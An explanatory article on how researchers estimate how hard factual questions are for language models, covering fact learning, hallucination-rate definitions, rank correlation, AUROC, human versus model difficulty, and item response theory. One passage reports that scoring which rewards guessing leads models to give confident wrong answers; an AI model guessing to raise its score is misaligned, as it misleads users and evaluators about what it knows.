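# Estimating how hard knowledge questions are for language models without human ratings

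## What does it mean for a fact to be hard for a language model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, the training corpus, and training adjusts the internal numbers (parameters) that determine its predictions. The model learns facts as well as grammar and style, so it can name the capital of Peru without looking it up. It also gets many factual questions wrong, some far more often than others, so anyone testing a model's factual knowledge needs an estimate of how hard each question is. Experts can rate the questions, but their ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and a question that is hard for a person may be easy for a model. Researchers can instead estimate difficulty from the answers that many models give, or from how often a fact appears in text.

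### How facts get into a model, and how researchers test for them

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how models learn facts in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, a model with public training data, and inserted invented passages into the training text, such as a description of a government of Mars. In some runs, the same passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each appearance raised the probability that the model assigned to the right words, but the probability fell again as training continued on other text. On this account, a model learns a fact through many small gains, each partly lost before the next.

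In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) say a model knows a fact only if it has stored the information independently of any particular wording. Remembering one sentence that mentions Paris as the capital of France does not count. They trained small models on made-up biographies and tested them on new sentences about the same people. The models first learned which birthplaces or employers were common overall, then for a long stretch did no better than an ideal guesser with those statistics and no information about any individual. They learned facts about particular people last, and at the same time began giving overconfident answers about people absent from the training data.

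A language model can also store only a limited amount of information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates that models store about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take roughly 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

A knowledge evaluation is a test made up of items, each a question or statement with a known correct answer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built a widely used one, SimpleQA, from 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, and it stayed in the set only if a second person independently reached the same answer. They estimate that about 3% of the items are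 still faulty, and an item with a wrong answer key looks extremely hard for every good model. Such a test measures stored knowledge only when search and other tools are switched off. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports near-perfect scores on a cleaned-up version of the set when models can use these tools.

Test makers want a difficulty score for each item partly to keep tests balanced. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generates new questions from Wikipedia for every run, so that no model can have seen them in training. Each new set could well be harder or easier than the last, so *HalluLens* sorts pages into ten difficulty bins and takes 500 pages from each.

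Difficulty scores also help identify where a model stops being reliable. A model with 60% overall accuracy could be right almost every time on familiar subjects and wrong almost every time on unfamiliar ones, so a user with a particular question needs to know which kind it is.

### Difficulty is not obscurity

An item's difficulty is the likelihood that a stated set of respondents will answer it wrongly, so it depends on who the respondents are. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, and for most of the work all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. This guarantees some difficulty only for GPT-4. As a check, they also tested Anthropic's Claude models. The best of these answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, so the questions were also hard for another developer's models.

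Difficulty does not carry over to newer models indefinitely. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) released *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions, in November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%. By October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm behind the test, was removing saturated questions (those that no longer separate the models) and adding new ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on the revised set. Most models score lower on the revision than on the original, purely because the questions changed.

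A fact is obscure if people have written little about it. Obscurity is one cause of difficulty, but some obscure facts are easy for a model and some widely covered facts are hard. The long tail is the many facts or entities that each appear rarely in text. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note that the literature has no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge, and they treat rarity as necessary but not sufficient for it.

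Plentiful text about a fact can make it harder for a model if enough of that text is wrong. Whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space is one of the best-known questions about the wall, but much of what people have written about it repeats the myth that it is. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists that claim among its examples of false statements by models. *TruthfulQA* (2021) named false answers that copy human misconceptions "imitative falsehoods" and predicted that larger models would give more of them, since they imitate their training text better. Its published examples come from GPT-3, and Bang and colleagues consider the test saturated because its questions have leaked into training data, so it is weak evidence of how often current models fall for famous myths. The effect of wrong text doesn't depend on those particular questions,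 though.

A model can guess that a Swedish villager about whom almost nobody has written was born in Sweden from the name alone. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored the novelist's birthplace or may only have recognised a Swedish-sounding name. They then tried the names of made-up people, about whom a model cannot have memorised anything, and collected thousands of cases in which models still gave confident, consistent answers. They also re-examined 1,209 items that earlier researchers had used to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The model had probably relied on such a shortcut for 510 of them, and 365 concerned facts so little known that it had probably never memorised them.

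How hard a fact is also depends on which wrong answers are available. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when models answer wrongly, they tend to name something better known than the correct answer, such as a more famous director than the one who made the film. An obscure fact is therefore harder when a closely related wrong answer is famous than an equally obscure fact with no such alternative.

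### Whose difficulty does a score describe?

An expert rating records an expert's opinion of how hard a question is for people. Experts can rate finished questions, or a test maker can write questions to a human standard. Jackson and colleagues set out to include only questions that a specialist in the field would know, but an automated agent wrote the questions, and they then tried each one on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. Their standard of difficulty was originally based on what people know but came to depend partly on how models performed, which is probably common.

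A difficulty score computed from many language models' answers describes how hard a question is for those models. The simplest score is the share of models that get the question wrong. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, improves on this by estimating the questions' difficulty and the language models' ability together from one table of right and wrong answers. Neither method needs human ratings of difficulty, but both require running the questions on a pool of language models first, and a different pool may give different scores.

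Counts from text involve no respondent. Corpus frequency is how often an entity or fact appears in a model's training text, and a co-occurrence count is the number of passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. *LMEnt* (2025) is an attempt to make such counts more accurate by tracking mentions of an entity instead of matching strings of letters. When the corpus is secret, researchers use a popularity proxy, a publicly available number that stands in for the count. Saynova and colleagues use Wikipedia page views, and Bang and colleagues use a page's centrality in a network. All of these measure obscurity, which indicates difficulty only to the extent that models get obscure facts wrong more often. That inference fails for both the Great Wall and the Swedish villager.

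### What can go wrong with an answer

A good difficulty score should predict how a model responds to an item in more detail than "right or wrong". A model may answer correctly, or it may hallucinate, meaning that it presents a false or invented answer as if it were known. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Bang and colleagues instead define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the prompt. Under that definition, an answer that was true when training ended but has since gone out of date is a factual error rather than a hallucination, and the same would hold for a myth copied faithfully from the training data.

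Abstention is declining to answer or saying "I don't know". How often a model abstains depends on more than its knowledge. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it, and developers who optimise for such tests will get models that guess. The effect is visible in *KGHaluBench* (2026), where Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the facts for 38.8% of the entities, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained much more.

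False acceptance means going along with a false statement, a false presupposition or a non-existent thing in the prompt. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models about invented species, medicines, businesses and other things, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Average false acceptance rates ranged from 6.9% for Llama-3.1-405B to 86.4% for Mistral-7B. Wording alone can change the rate a lot. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models failed on 33.4% of questions about what a non-existent concept means, but only 16.2% of questions about whether it exists. A response can also fall between acceptance and correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when models correct a user's false claim, they tend to do so indirectly and mix in some affirmation, which may leave the user's belief unchanged.

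### The same counts, three hallucination rates

Papers report a "hallucination rate" as though the term had one meaning. Suppose that two models take a test of 1,000 items, with these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 150 |
| Hallucinated | 300 | 200 |
| Abstained | 200 | 650 |
| Hallucinations / all items | 30% | 20% |
| Hallucinations / attempted items | 37.5% | 57% |
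| Hallucinations / items not answered correctly | 60% | 24% |

If we divide hallucinations by all items, B looks safer. If we divide by attempted items (correct plus hallucinated), B looks much worse, because more than half of the answers it gives are false. Dividing by the items the model failed to get right makes B look much safer again, because it usually abstained when it lacked the answer.

The same reversal occurs in real results. On SimpleQA in 2024, Claude 3 Haiku answered 19.6% of items wrongly and skipped 75.3%, while GPT-4o answered 60.8% wrongly and skipped 1.0%. Haiku's error rate is about a third of GPT-4o's over all items, but higher over attempted items, at about 79% compared with 61%.

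All three denominators are in current use. The *KGHaluBench* figures above are shares of all responses, and Bang and colleagues divide by attempted answers. Jackson and colleagues divide by all responses that are not fully correct, and *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report of an Arabic-centred model family, reports the complement, the share of those responses on which the model abstains. A rate with this last denominator is a very poor measure of how much a model knows. On the current AA-Omniscience table, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates, at 4%, and a small model, LFM3-1.7B, is third at 8%.

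The choice between computing the hallucination rate over all items and over only attempted items also affects any test of a difficulty measure. Bang and colleagues found that Llama and Claude models refused more often in the hardest bin. Those refusals lower the all-items rate in that bin, so a good difficulty score can look like a poor predictor of hallucination. Restricting the test to attempted items removes that problem but introduces a milder one, because the items a model attempts are not a random sample.

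### Rank correlation and AUROC

Difficulty scores come in incompatible units (a rating from 1 to 5, a count of passages), so researchers usually compare the order in which two measures put the items. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, replaces each score by its rank. With $n$ items, no ties, and $d$ for the difference between an item's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If one measure ranks five items 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. (Frequency should run opposite to difficulty, so a useful count correlates negatively with it unless someone flips the sign first.)

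Measured correlations are often modest. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) correlated how common a country's name is in text with how strongly models favoured the capital they had memorised when the prompt contradicted it. In 17 of 31 models, ρ was at least 0.3 and this preference differed by at least five percentage points between the tenth of countries named most often and the tenth named least often. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, ρ was about 0.

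Researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a score predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model hallucinated. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen failure as harder than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. A score no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect score gets 1.

Suppose a model hallucinates on items with difficulty scores of 9 and 4, and answers correctly on items scored 6, 3 and 1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six pairs of a failure and a success, so AUROC is 0.83. Suppose the model also abstains on an item scored 10. If the analyst leaves that item out, AUROC stays at 0.83. If the analyst counts it as a success because the model did not hallucinate, only five of the eight pairs are in the right order, and AUROC drops to 0.63.

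## Do human difficulty ratings track what models find hard?

Questions that people find hard tend to be harder for language models too, but the relationship is usually weak. Most measured rank correlations are below about 0.4, and some are close to zero or negative. Nearly all of them come from questions about mathematics, science or reading, so they are limited evidence about how hard questions on obscure facts are for models.

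### Judged and observed difficulty

The most direct human rating is an expert's label of easy, medium or hard. Many school tests have a grade level instead, on the assumption that a question for eighth-graders is harder than one for third-graders. Two scales from education research classify questions by the thinking they require. Bloom's taxonomy goes from remembering to understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating. Depth of Knowledge goes from recall at level 1 to extended thinking at level 4.

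Neither scale would help much with a test of factual knowledge. Naming the capital of Peru and naming the 2010 winner of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award are both pure recall, so both get the lowest level. Grade level has a similar problem, since no school teaches the award's winners in any grade.

All these ratings are judgments, which may be wrong about how test-takers will do. A pass rate, the share of test-takers who answer correctly, measures actual performance but takes more work to obtain. For example, more than 300 medical students try out each question of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE).

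Some papers also treat question length, answer length or the number of reasoning steps in the solution as "human" measures of difficulty. People may well find longer problems harder, but these measures don't use human ratings, so a high correlation between one of them and model errors isn't evidence that human judgment predicts those errors.

### How closely human measures match model errors

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. Models tended to get wrong the questions that people expected to be hard, so human judgments of difficulty seemed to match what models found hard fairly well. But models also made errors on easy questions, and the larger, more heavily tuned models often gave a plausible wrong answer where earlier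 ones had avoided the question.

Later comparisons, which mostly rank individual questions within one test, have found a weaker relationship. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took right and wrong answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results. From these they computed fitted difficulties (the difficulty parameters of an IRT model) for six datasets, using between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each. They then correlated the fitted difficulties with whatever human measures each dataset had, and did the same for two smaller datasets in an appendix. Most of the correlations were weaker than 0.3 in either direction. The strongest positive ones, with some of the negative ones for comparison, were:

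| Measure | Dataset | Correlation with fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.49 |
| Question length | BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 0.42 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR (questions about long stories) | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | −0.28 |

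The three highest figures are all for counts, and the same counts have negative correlations on other datasets. The 0.56 for answer length may be unreliable, because a caption in the paper's appendix describes the correlations for answer length as consistently negative. Human judgments of difficulty did worse. On ARC, a set of school science questions, grade levels, Bloom levels, Depth of Knowledge levels and expert ratings from 1 to 3 all correlated only weakly with fitted difficulty.

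Coarse labels are not enough to explain results this low. If experts sorted the items into three equal groups, in perfect agreement with fitted difficulty, ties within each group would lower ρ only to $\sqrt{1 - 1/3^2} \approx 0.94$. Uneven labels can lower ρ much further. With two labels, one covering 90% of the items, ρ cannot exceed $\sqrt{3 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.52$. A narrow range of difficulty also weakens correlations. The MATH comparison used only problems from Level 5, the hardest of the dataset's own levels, so it doesn't test whether those levels predict model errors.

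Human ratings and model difficulty disagree sharply on some questions. One third-grade question is about what happens when a rolling ball is pushed in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth of ARC for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A postgraduate question about a distinctive feature of "High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering", a way of depositing thin films, was in the easiest tenth of its dataset. The technique is obscure, but the question is multiple-choice and the right option mentions short, intense pulses, which can more or less be guessed from the word "impulse".

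When most models fail a third-grade question, the answer key may be wrong. Kordi and colleagues manually checked the hardest tenth of each dataset and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K, they found five faulty items, less than 4% of that tenth. They also tested two Qwen3 models from outside the original pool, whose accuracy fell as fitted difficulty rose. The fitted scores therefore measure something that carries over to other models, and noise in them is unlikely to be the main reason for the low correlations.

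*RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a somewhat higher correlation of 0.34 between fitted difficulty and the difficulty ratings in DeepMath, a collection of hard mathematics questions, using 35 models and 2,000 problems. The share of models that failed each question correlated with the ratings about as strongly (also 0.34), while difficulties fitted from Qwen models alone correlated at only 0.28. The ratings follow a scale that people devised for competition problems, but the paper's description suggests that a language model assigned them, so these correlations are weak evidence about the judgment of human experts.

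### Pass rates do only slightly better

Difficulty measured from people's performance, rather than their judgments, may still correlate only modestly with difficulty for models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models the questions from four examinations that had difficulty data from real students. The correlation between the models' fitted difficulty and student difficulty was 0.39 for SAT mathematics, 0.31 for a Cambridge test of English reading, 0.30 for SAT reading and writing, and 0.13 for the USMLE.

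The very low USMLE correlation is partly a ceiling effect. For 75.6% of the questions, at least 90% of the models answered correctly. With 21 models, this means that three quarters of the questions differ only in whether 19, 20 or all 21 models got them right, which leaves very little difference in difficulty to compare with human ratings. Even among the third of questions that were hardest for medical students, 70.4% were easy for nearly every model. There were no USMLE questions that students found easy and most models got wrong. Weaker models or harder questions could give quite a different correlation.

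Word puzzles do produce the reverse case. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 puzzles from the New York Times Spelling Bee, in which players form words from seven given letters. They had success rates from 10,000 players per puzzle, some of whom may have used the site's hints. Correlations between human difficulty and how often models missed a word ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. About 91% of players found "data", but it was missing from the answers of 94% of the model configurations, and "papa" was nearly as lopsided. The models surely know both words. They failed to retrieve them under an unusual constraint, so a question can be hard for a model even when the knowledge it needs is very common. (Of the 39 configurations, 30 were versions of Qwen3, the weakest family tested, which raises the miss rates.)

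The relationship is also weak in marking. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results and found that how hard children's short answers were for human experts to score had no observed effect on how well models scored them.

### Human difficulty inside the model

An experiment at Oxford seems to point the other way. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) examined the activations of 60 models, the numbers each model computes internally as it processes a prompt. For each model, they trained linear probes, which predict a problem's difficulty from a weighted sum of those numbers, and tested them on problems left out of the training.

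The best probe's predictions correlated with human difficulty at 0.88 for problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and at 0.81 for programming problems from the Codeforces website, where the scores also come from human results. For GSM8K, where the scores come from the success rates of language models, the best correlation was only 0.58. All three figures are probably a little too high, because each is the best result from many layers and positions in each model. The paper concludes that models represent difficulty for humans more clearly than difficulty for other models.

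This is compatible with the weak correlations above, because a probe measures whether information is present in a model, while a fitted difficulty measures whether models fail. Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 competition problems and fails the other five through careless arithmetic. A probe could still use its activations to rank all 100 problems by how many people solve them, perhaps from their topic and wording, even if the model's errors were unrelated to that ranking. How well a probe works also doesn't seem to depend much on the model's ability to solve the problems. A probe on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters reached 0.84 on the AMC problems, almost as high as probes on models more than 100 times its size.

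The two papers also measure human difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues mostly used judgments and counts, whereas the AMC scores come from the success rates of people who attempted the problems. If judgments are a noisy measure of what people find hard, success rates should be easier to predict.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that human difficulty is better represented than model-derived difficulty, because no dataset in the experiment had both kinds of score. Probes may do better on competition problems than on school word problems, whether the scores come from humans or models, because competition problems vary more in difficulty or in more recognisable ways. Training probes on human and model-derived scores for the same problems would settle this.

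Lugoloobi and Russell also followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through further training on mathematics problems. The probes for human difficulty mostly held steady or improved, while those for model-derived difficulty got worse, by up to 50% in some layers. They take this as a sign that model-derived scores go out of date as models improve. That seems plausible, since the scores reflect what an older set of models found hard, but the evidence comes from a single training run of one small model.

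A probe like this could estimate how hard new problems are for people if it had enough human results to train on. Those estimates would not by themselves predict which problems the model will get wrong.

### Asking a language model to rate difficulty

Collecting human results is slow, so researchers have tried asking a language model how hard a question would be for students. Li, Chen and colleagues did this with the same four examinations, giving each model the question and its correct answer. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with student results, ranging from 0.41 for SAT mathematics to 0.13 for the USMLE. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, at 0.44, while GPT-5 averaged 0.34 although it is the more capable model.

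Li, Chen and colleagues explain this as a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that answers a question easily does not recognise what makes it hard for a student. The ratings fit this account because they clustered at the easy end of the scale. Telling a model to act as a weak student barely helped, usually changing its own accuracy on the questions by less than one percentage point. Averaging the ratings that a model gave in several student roles raised the overall correlation from 0.28 to 0.35 and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute this gain to averaging out noise rather than to successful role-play.

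They also say that the models' fitted difficulty matches student difficulty even less well than the models' ratings do. That is true in comparison with the better raters, such as GPT-4.1, but the match between fitted and student difficulty averages 0.28 over the four examinations, the same as the average for the models' ratings.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, looked more closely at the bias towards "easy". They asked models to label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard, and compared the labels with the known levels. GPT-4.1 was right on 61.8% of the 217 test questions at its best setting. GPT-5, at its default setting, did not call a single question hard, and labelled 57% of the hard ones easy. GPT-5.4 recognised fewer than 5% of the hard questions. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer made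 things worse, with accuracy falling from 49.8% at minimal effort to 39.6% at high effort. (This is not fully independent evidence, since the two papers share several authors and apparently many questions.)

A rater that rates questions as easier than they are can still put them in roughly the right order. GPT-5's labels had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true difficulty levels, close to the 0.50 of GPT-4.1 at its default setting, even though GPT-5 was much less accurate (39.2% against 53.5%). The bias therefore harms rankings less than the accuracy gap suggests, but it is a serious problem for picking out hard questions or generating new ones of a given difficulty.

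Li, Chen and colleagues measured how well these ratings predict the models' own errors, which matters more for testing models. The average AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance, and GPT-5 did best with 0.67. The models were rating difficulty for students, so this isn't a direct test of whether they can predict their own failures. But ratings obtained this way are a poor substitute for running the questions on the models.

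### Obscure facts

None of these studies had experts rate how obscure a fact is. The USMLE comes closest to testing stored knowledge, and its results are the worst of the four examinations, both for fitted difficulty and for models' ratings. But medical examination content is not very obscure, since textbooks cover it at length. It is probably hard for students mainly because they have to memorise so much of it, which matters far less to a model trained on an enormous corpus.

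Human and model difficulty could well agree better on little-known facts. If few people have written about a fact, few people are likely to know it, and a model has had little text to learn it from. The geography questions of Zhou and colleagues are relevant here, but their difficulty was measured by how little known a city is, which is a proxy based on popularity and not an expert's rating.

Pass rates would be of little use for such facts. If none of 300 people can answer either of two questions, both have a pass rate of zero, even if one fact appears in a thousand documents and the other in three. An expert might still rank them, but only within a field they know well, and a test such as AA-Omniscience covers many fields. A proper study would need several specialists in each field to rate the same facts independently. If the specialists disagreed much with one another, their ratings could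 not predict model errors well either.

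## How is difficulty estimated from the answers of many models?

The simplest measure of a question's difficulty is its error rate, the share of models that get it wrong. Item response theory (IRT) is meant to improve on this, but its simplest version ranks questions exactly as the error rate does when every model has answered every question. IRT is more useful when answers are missing, when some questions separate strong models from weak ones better than others do, or when an evaluator wants to place questions and models on one scale. Both measures are least informative about very obscure facts, because almost no model knows them.

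### From a table of answers to a difficulty score

Suppose that five models each answer four items, with these invented results (1 is right, 0 is wrong):

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Error rate | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | |

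The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, gives each language model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each item $j$ a difficulty $b_j$. The probability of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

An item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27% chance for an item of difficulty 2.

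Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e$, about 2.7, whatever the item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, shows that the item's difficulty therefore cancels out when we compare two models' odds. If the Rasch model is correct, any set of items gives the same comparison apart from noise.

Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. In the Rasch model, this happens when the expected number of right answers equals the actual number in every row and every column. For the table above, the difficulties are about −1.94, −0.61, 0.61 and 1.94. Models A and B get an ability of 1.57, C gets 0, and D and E get −1.57. With these values, model D had only a 10% chance of answering item 3 correctly, but it did. A few surprises like that are normal, but many would mean that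 the Rasch model describes the data poorly.

### Discrimination and guessing

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a_j$ for each item, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

With a discrimination of 2, the 73% and 27% above become 88% and 12%. With a discrimination of 0.5, they become 62% and 38%.

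When items differ in discrimination, the same difficulty ranking may not hold for every model. Suppose item X has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and item Y has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. A weak model with ability −1 has a 38% chance of answering X correctly and a 5% chance on Y. A strong model with ability 2 has a 73% chance on X and a 95% chance on Y. Y is therefore easier than X for the strong model, even though Y has the higher difficulty parameter.

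The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter $c_j$, the chance that even a very weak model has of answering correctly:

$$P(\text{right}) = c_j + (1 - c_j)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

With four answer options, $c$ might be about 0.25, which raises the 27% chance to 45%. Guessing should hardly matter for a question like who won a particular award in 2010, but it could matter for a question about a person's country of birth if the name suggests the answer.

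IRT models with extra parameters often fit the answers better. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted IRT models to eight safety benchmarks taken by up to 192 language models. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. Adding a guessing parameter improved a standard measure of fit on only one.

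But a better fit doesn't guarantee a more useful difficulty score. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted all three versions to the answers of about 100 models. They kept the half of the items that each version rated as most informative, then checked whether scores on that half ranked new models in the same order as the full test. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the median rank correlation was 1.00 for the one-parameter version, 0.83 for the two-parameter version and 0.69 for the three-parameter version. Randomly chosen items achieve about 0.7. A perfect correlation from half of a short test seems suspiciously high, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, 100 models are plausibly too few to estimate the extra parameters well.

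### Fitting an IRT model step by step

The first step is to collect the models' answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked each model each question once, at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model's output as consistent as possible. They then dropped answers that the automatic grader could not score and questions on which every model had the same result, which reduced the number of questions from 5,255 to 5,067. Kordi and colleagues reused leaderboard results instead of running thousands of models themselves.

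An evaluator can put the same question to a language model many times in separate sessions, which doesn't work with people because they remember the question. Repetition gives a better estimate of that model's chance of answering correctly, but it doesn't add new respondents, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. In their simulations, the uncertainty in a question's estimated difficulty fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many models.

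How many models are enough also depends on the item. If the abilities are known, the standard error of a Rasch difficulty (its typical estimation error) is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i(1 - P_i)}}$$

where $P_i$ is model $i$'s chance of success. With 100 models that each have a 50% chance, the standard error is 0.2. If each has only a 2% chance, it is 0.71. A pool that is large enough for ordinary questions can be much too small for obscure ones.

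To get more information from a small pool of models on a multiple-choice test, Takayama and Shimizu record the probability that each model assigns to the correct option, instead of only whether it was right. In their simulations, they started with 100 models scored only as right or wrong. Adding 50 models measured by probability improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 scored as right or wrong. However, they assumed these probabilities are much less noisy than single answers, and many developers don't make them available.

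The scale has to be fixed by convention, because adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted chances unchanged, so the data can't determine where zero is. In the two-parameter model, the size of a unit is also arbitrary. A common choice is to give the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the mean ability is always 0, repeating the test with models that are all one unit better will make every difficulty one unit lower. Difficulties from different analyses therefore can't be compared unless shared items or models link them. The convention doesn't affect the order of the items within one analysis.

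The analyst also has to choose an estimator, the procedure that computes the values:

- Joint maximum likelihood, which produced the values for the small table above, estimates all abilities and difficulties together. *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, a teaching module, explains that this biases the item estimates, because every added respondent brings another unknown ability.
- Marginal maximum likelihood avoids that problem by averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually a normal (bell-shaped) one.
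- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws many sets of plausible values, which also shows how uncertain each value is. It can be extremely slow on large tables.
- Variational inference replaces the exact calculation with a simpler approximation. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) developed a version to get most of the benefits of the slow methods at a much lower cost.

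Small pools of models usually need priors, which are assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values. Without them, an item that perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones gets an infinite discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. On a test called AdvBench, 28% remained without priors and 68% with them.

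The last step is to check the results on models left out of the fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly fitted on 75% of their models and tested on the other 25%. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used a stricter check in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted two-parameter models to the answers of 102 language models, leaving out the six they planned to test and any close relatives, such as a smaller version of the same model.

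### When the plain error rate is just as good

In the small table, difficulty rises in the same order as the error rate, and this must happen whenever the table is complete. At the best fit, the difficulty of item $j$ satisfies

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}} = \text{number of models that got item } j \text{ right}$$

If every model answered every item, the sum for each item includes the same abilities. The sum gets smaller as $b_j$ gets larger, so an item with fewer right answers has a higher difficulty, and items with the same number of right answers have equal difficulty. It makes no difference which models were right, so an item that only the weakest model gets right has the same Rasch difficulty as one that only the strongest gets right.

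The rank correlation between Rasch difficulty and error rate is therefore 1, apart from small errors from approximate estimators. The two measures will also have the same AUROC and the same rank correlation with any other variable. If each of Kordi and colleagues' models answered every question in a dataset, plain error rates would have shown the same weak agreement with human ratings as IRT did, although the paper presents IRT as an improvement on average accuracy. Dhar and colleagues come close to testing this equivalence directly. When they chose items in one language and ranked new models in another, choosing by average accuracy gave a rank correlation of 0.954 on their mathematics test, compared with 0.949 for the Rasch model. On Global MMLU the figures were 0.879 and 0.877.

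Error rate and estimated difficulty space items differently. For a pool of models with ability 0, an increase in error rate from 50% to 60% corresponds to a 0.4 increase in difficulty, while an increase from 89% to 99% corresponds to a 2.5 increase. The results of averages and regressions therefore depend on which measure is used.

IRT can produce a better ranking than the error rate when the table has gaps. Suppose two items both have difficulty 1, but one was given only to models with ability 2 and the other only to models with ability 0. Their error rates will be about 27% and 73%. An IRT model can correct for this difference if the two groups of models also answered some of the same items. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, argues that simple averages give substantially misleading rankings when a table has many gaps and the items differ a lot in difficulty. Gaps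 are common because tests change. For example, Artificial Analysis replaced saturated questions in AA-Omniscience, so any older model that it didn't run again would have no answers to the new ones.

The correction only works if answers are missing for reasons unrelated to whether they would have been correct. According to Winsteps' *Estimation methods*, the documentation of a Rasch analysis program, missing data make estimates less precise but do not bias them if the data fit the Rasch model. If developers published only the results that made their models look good, the items in those results would seem easier than they are.

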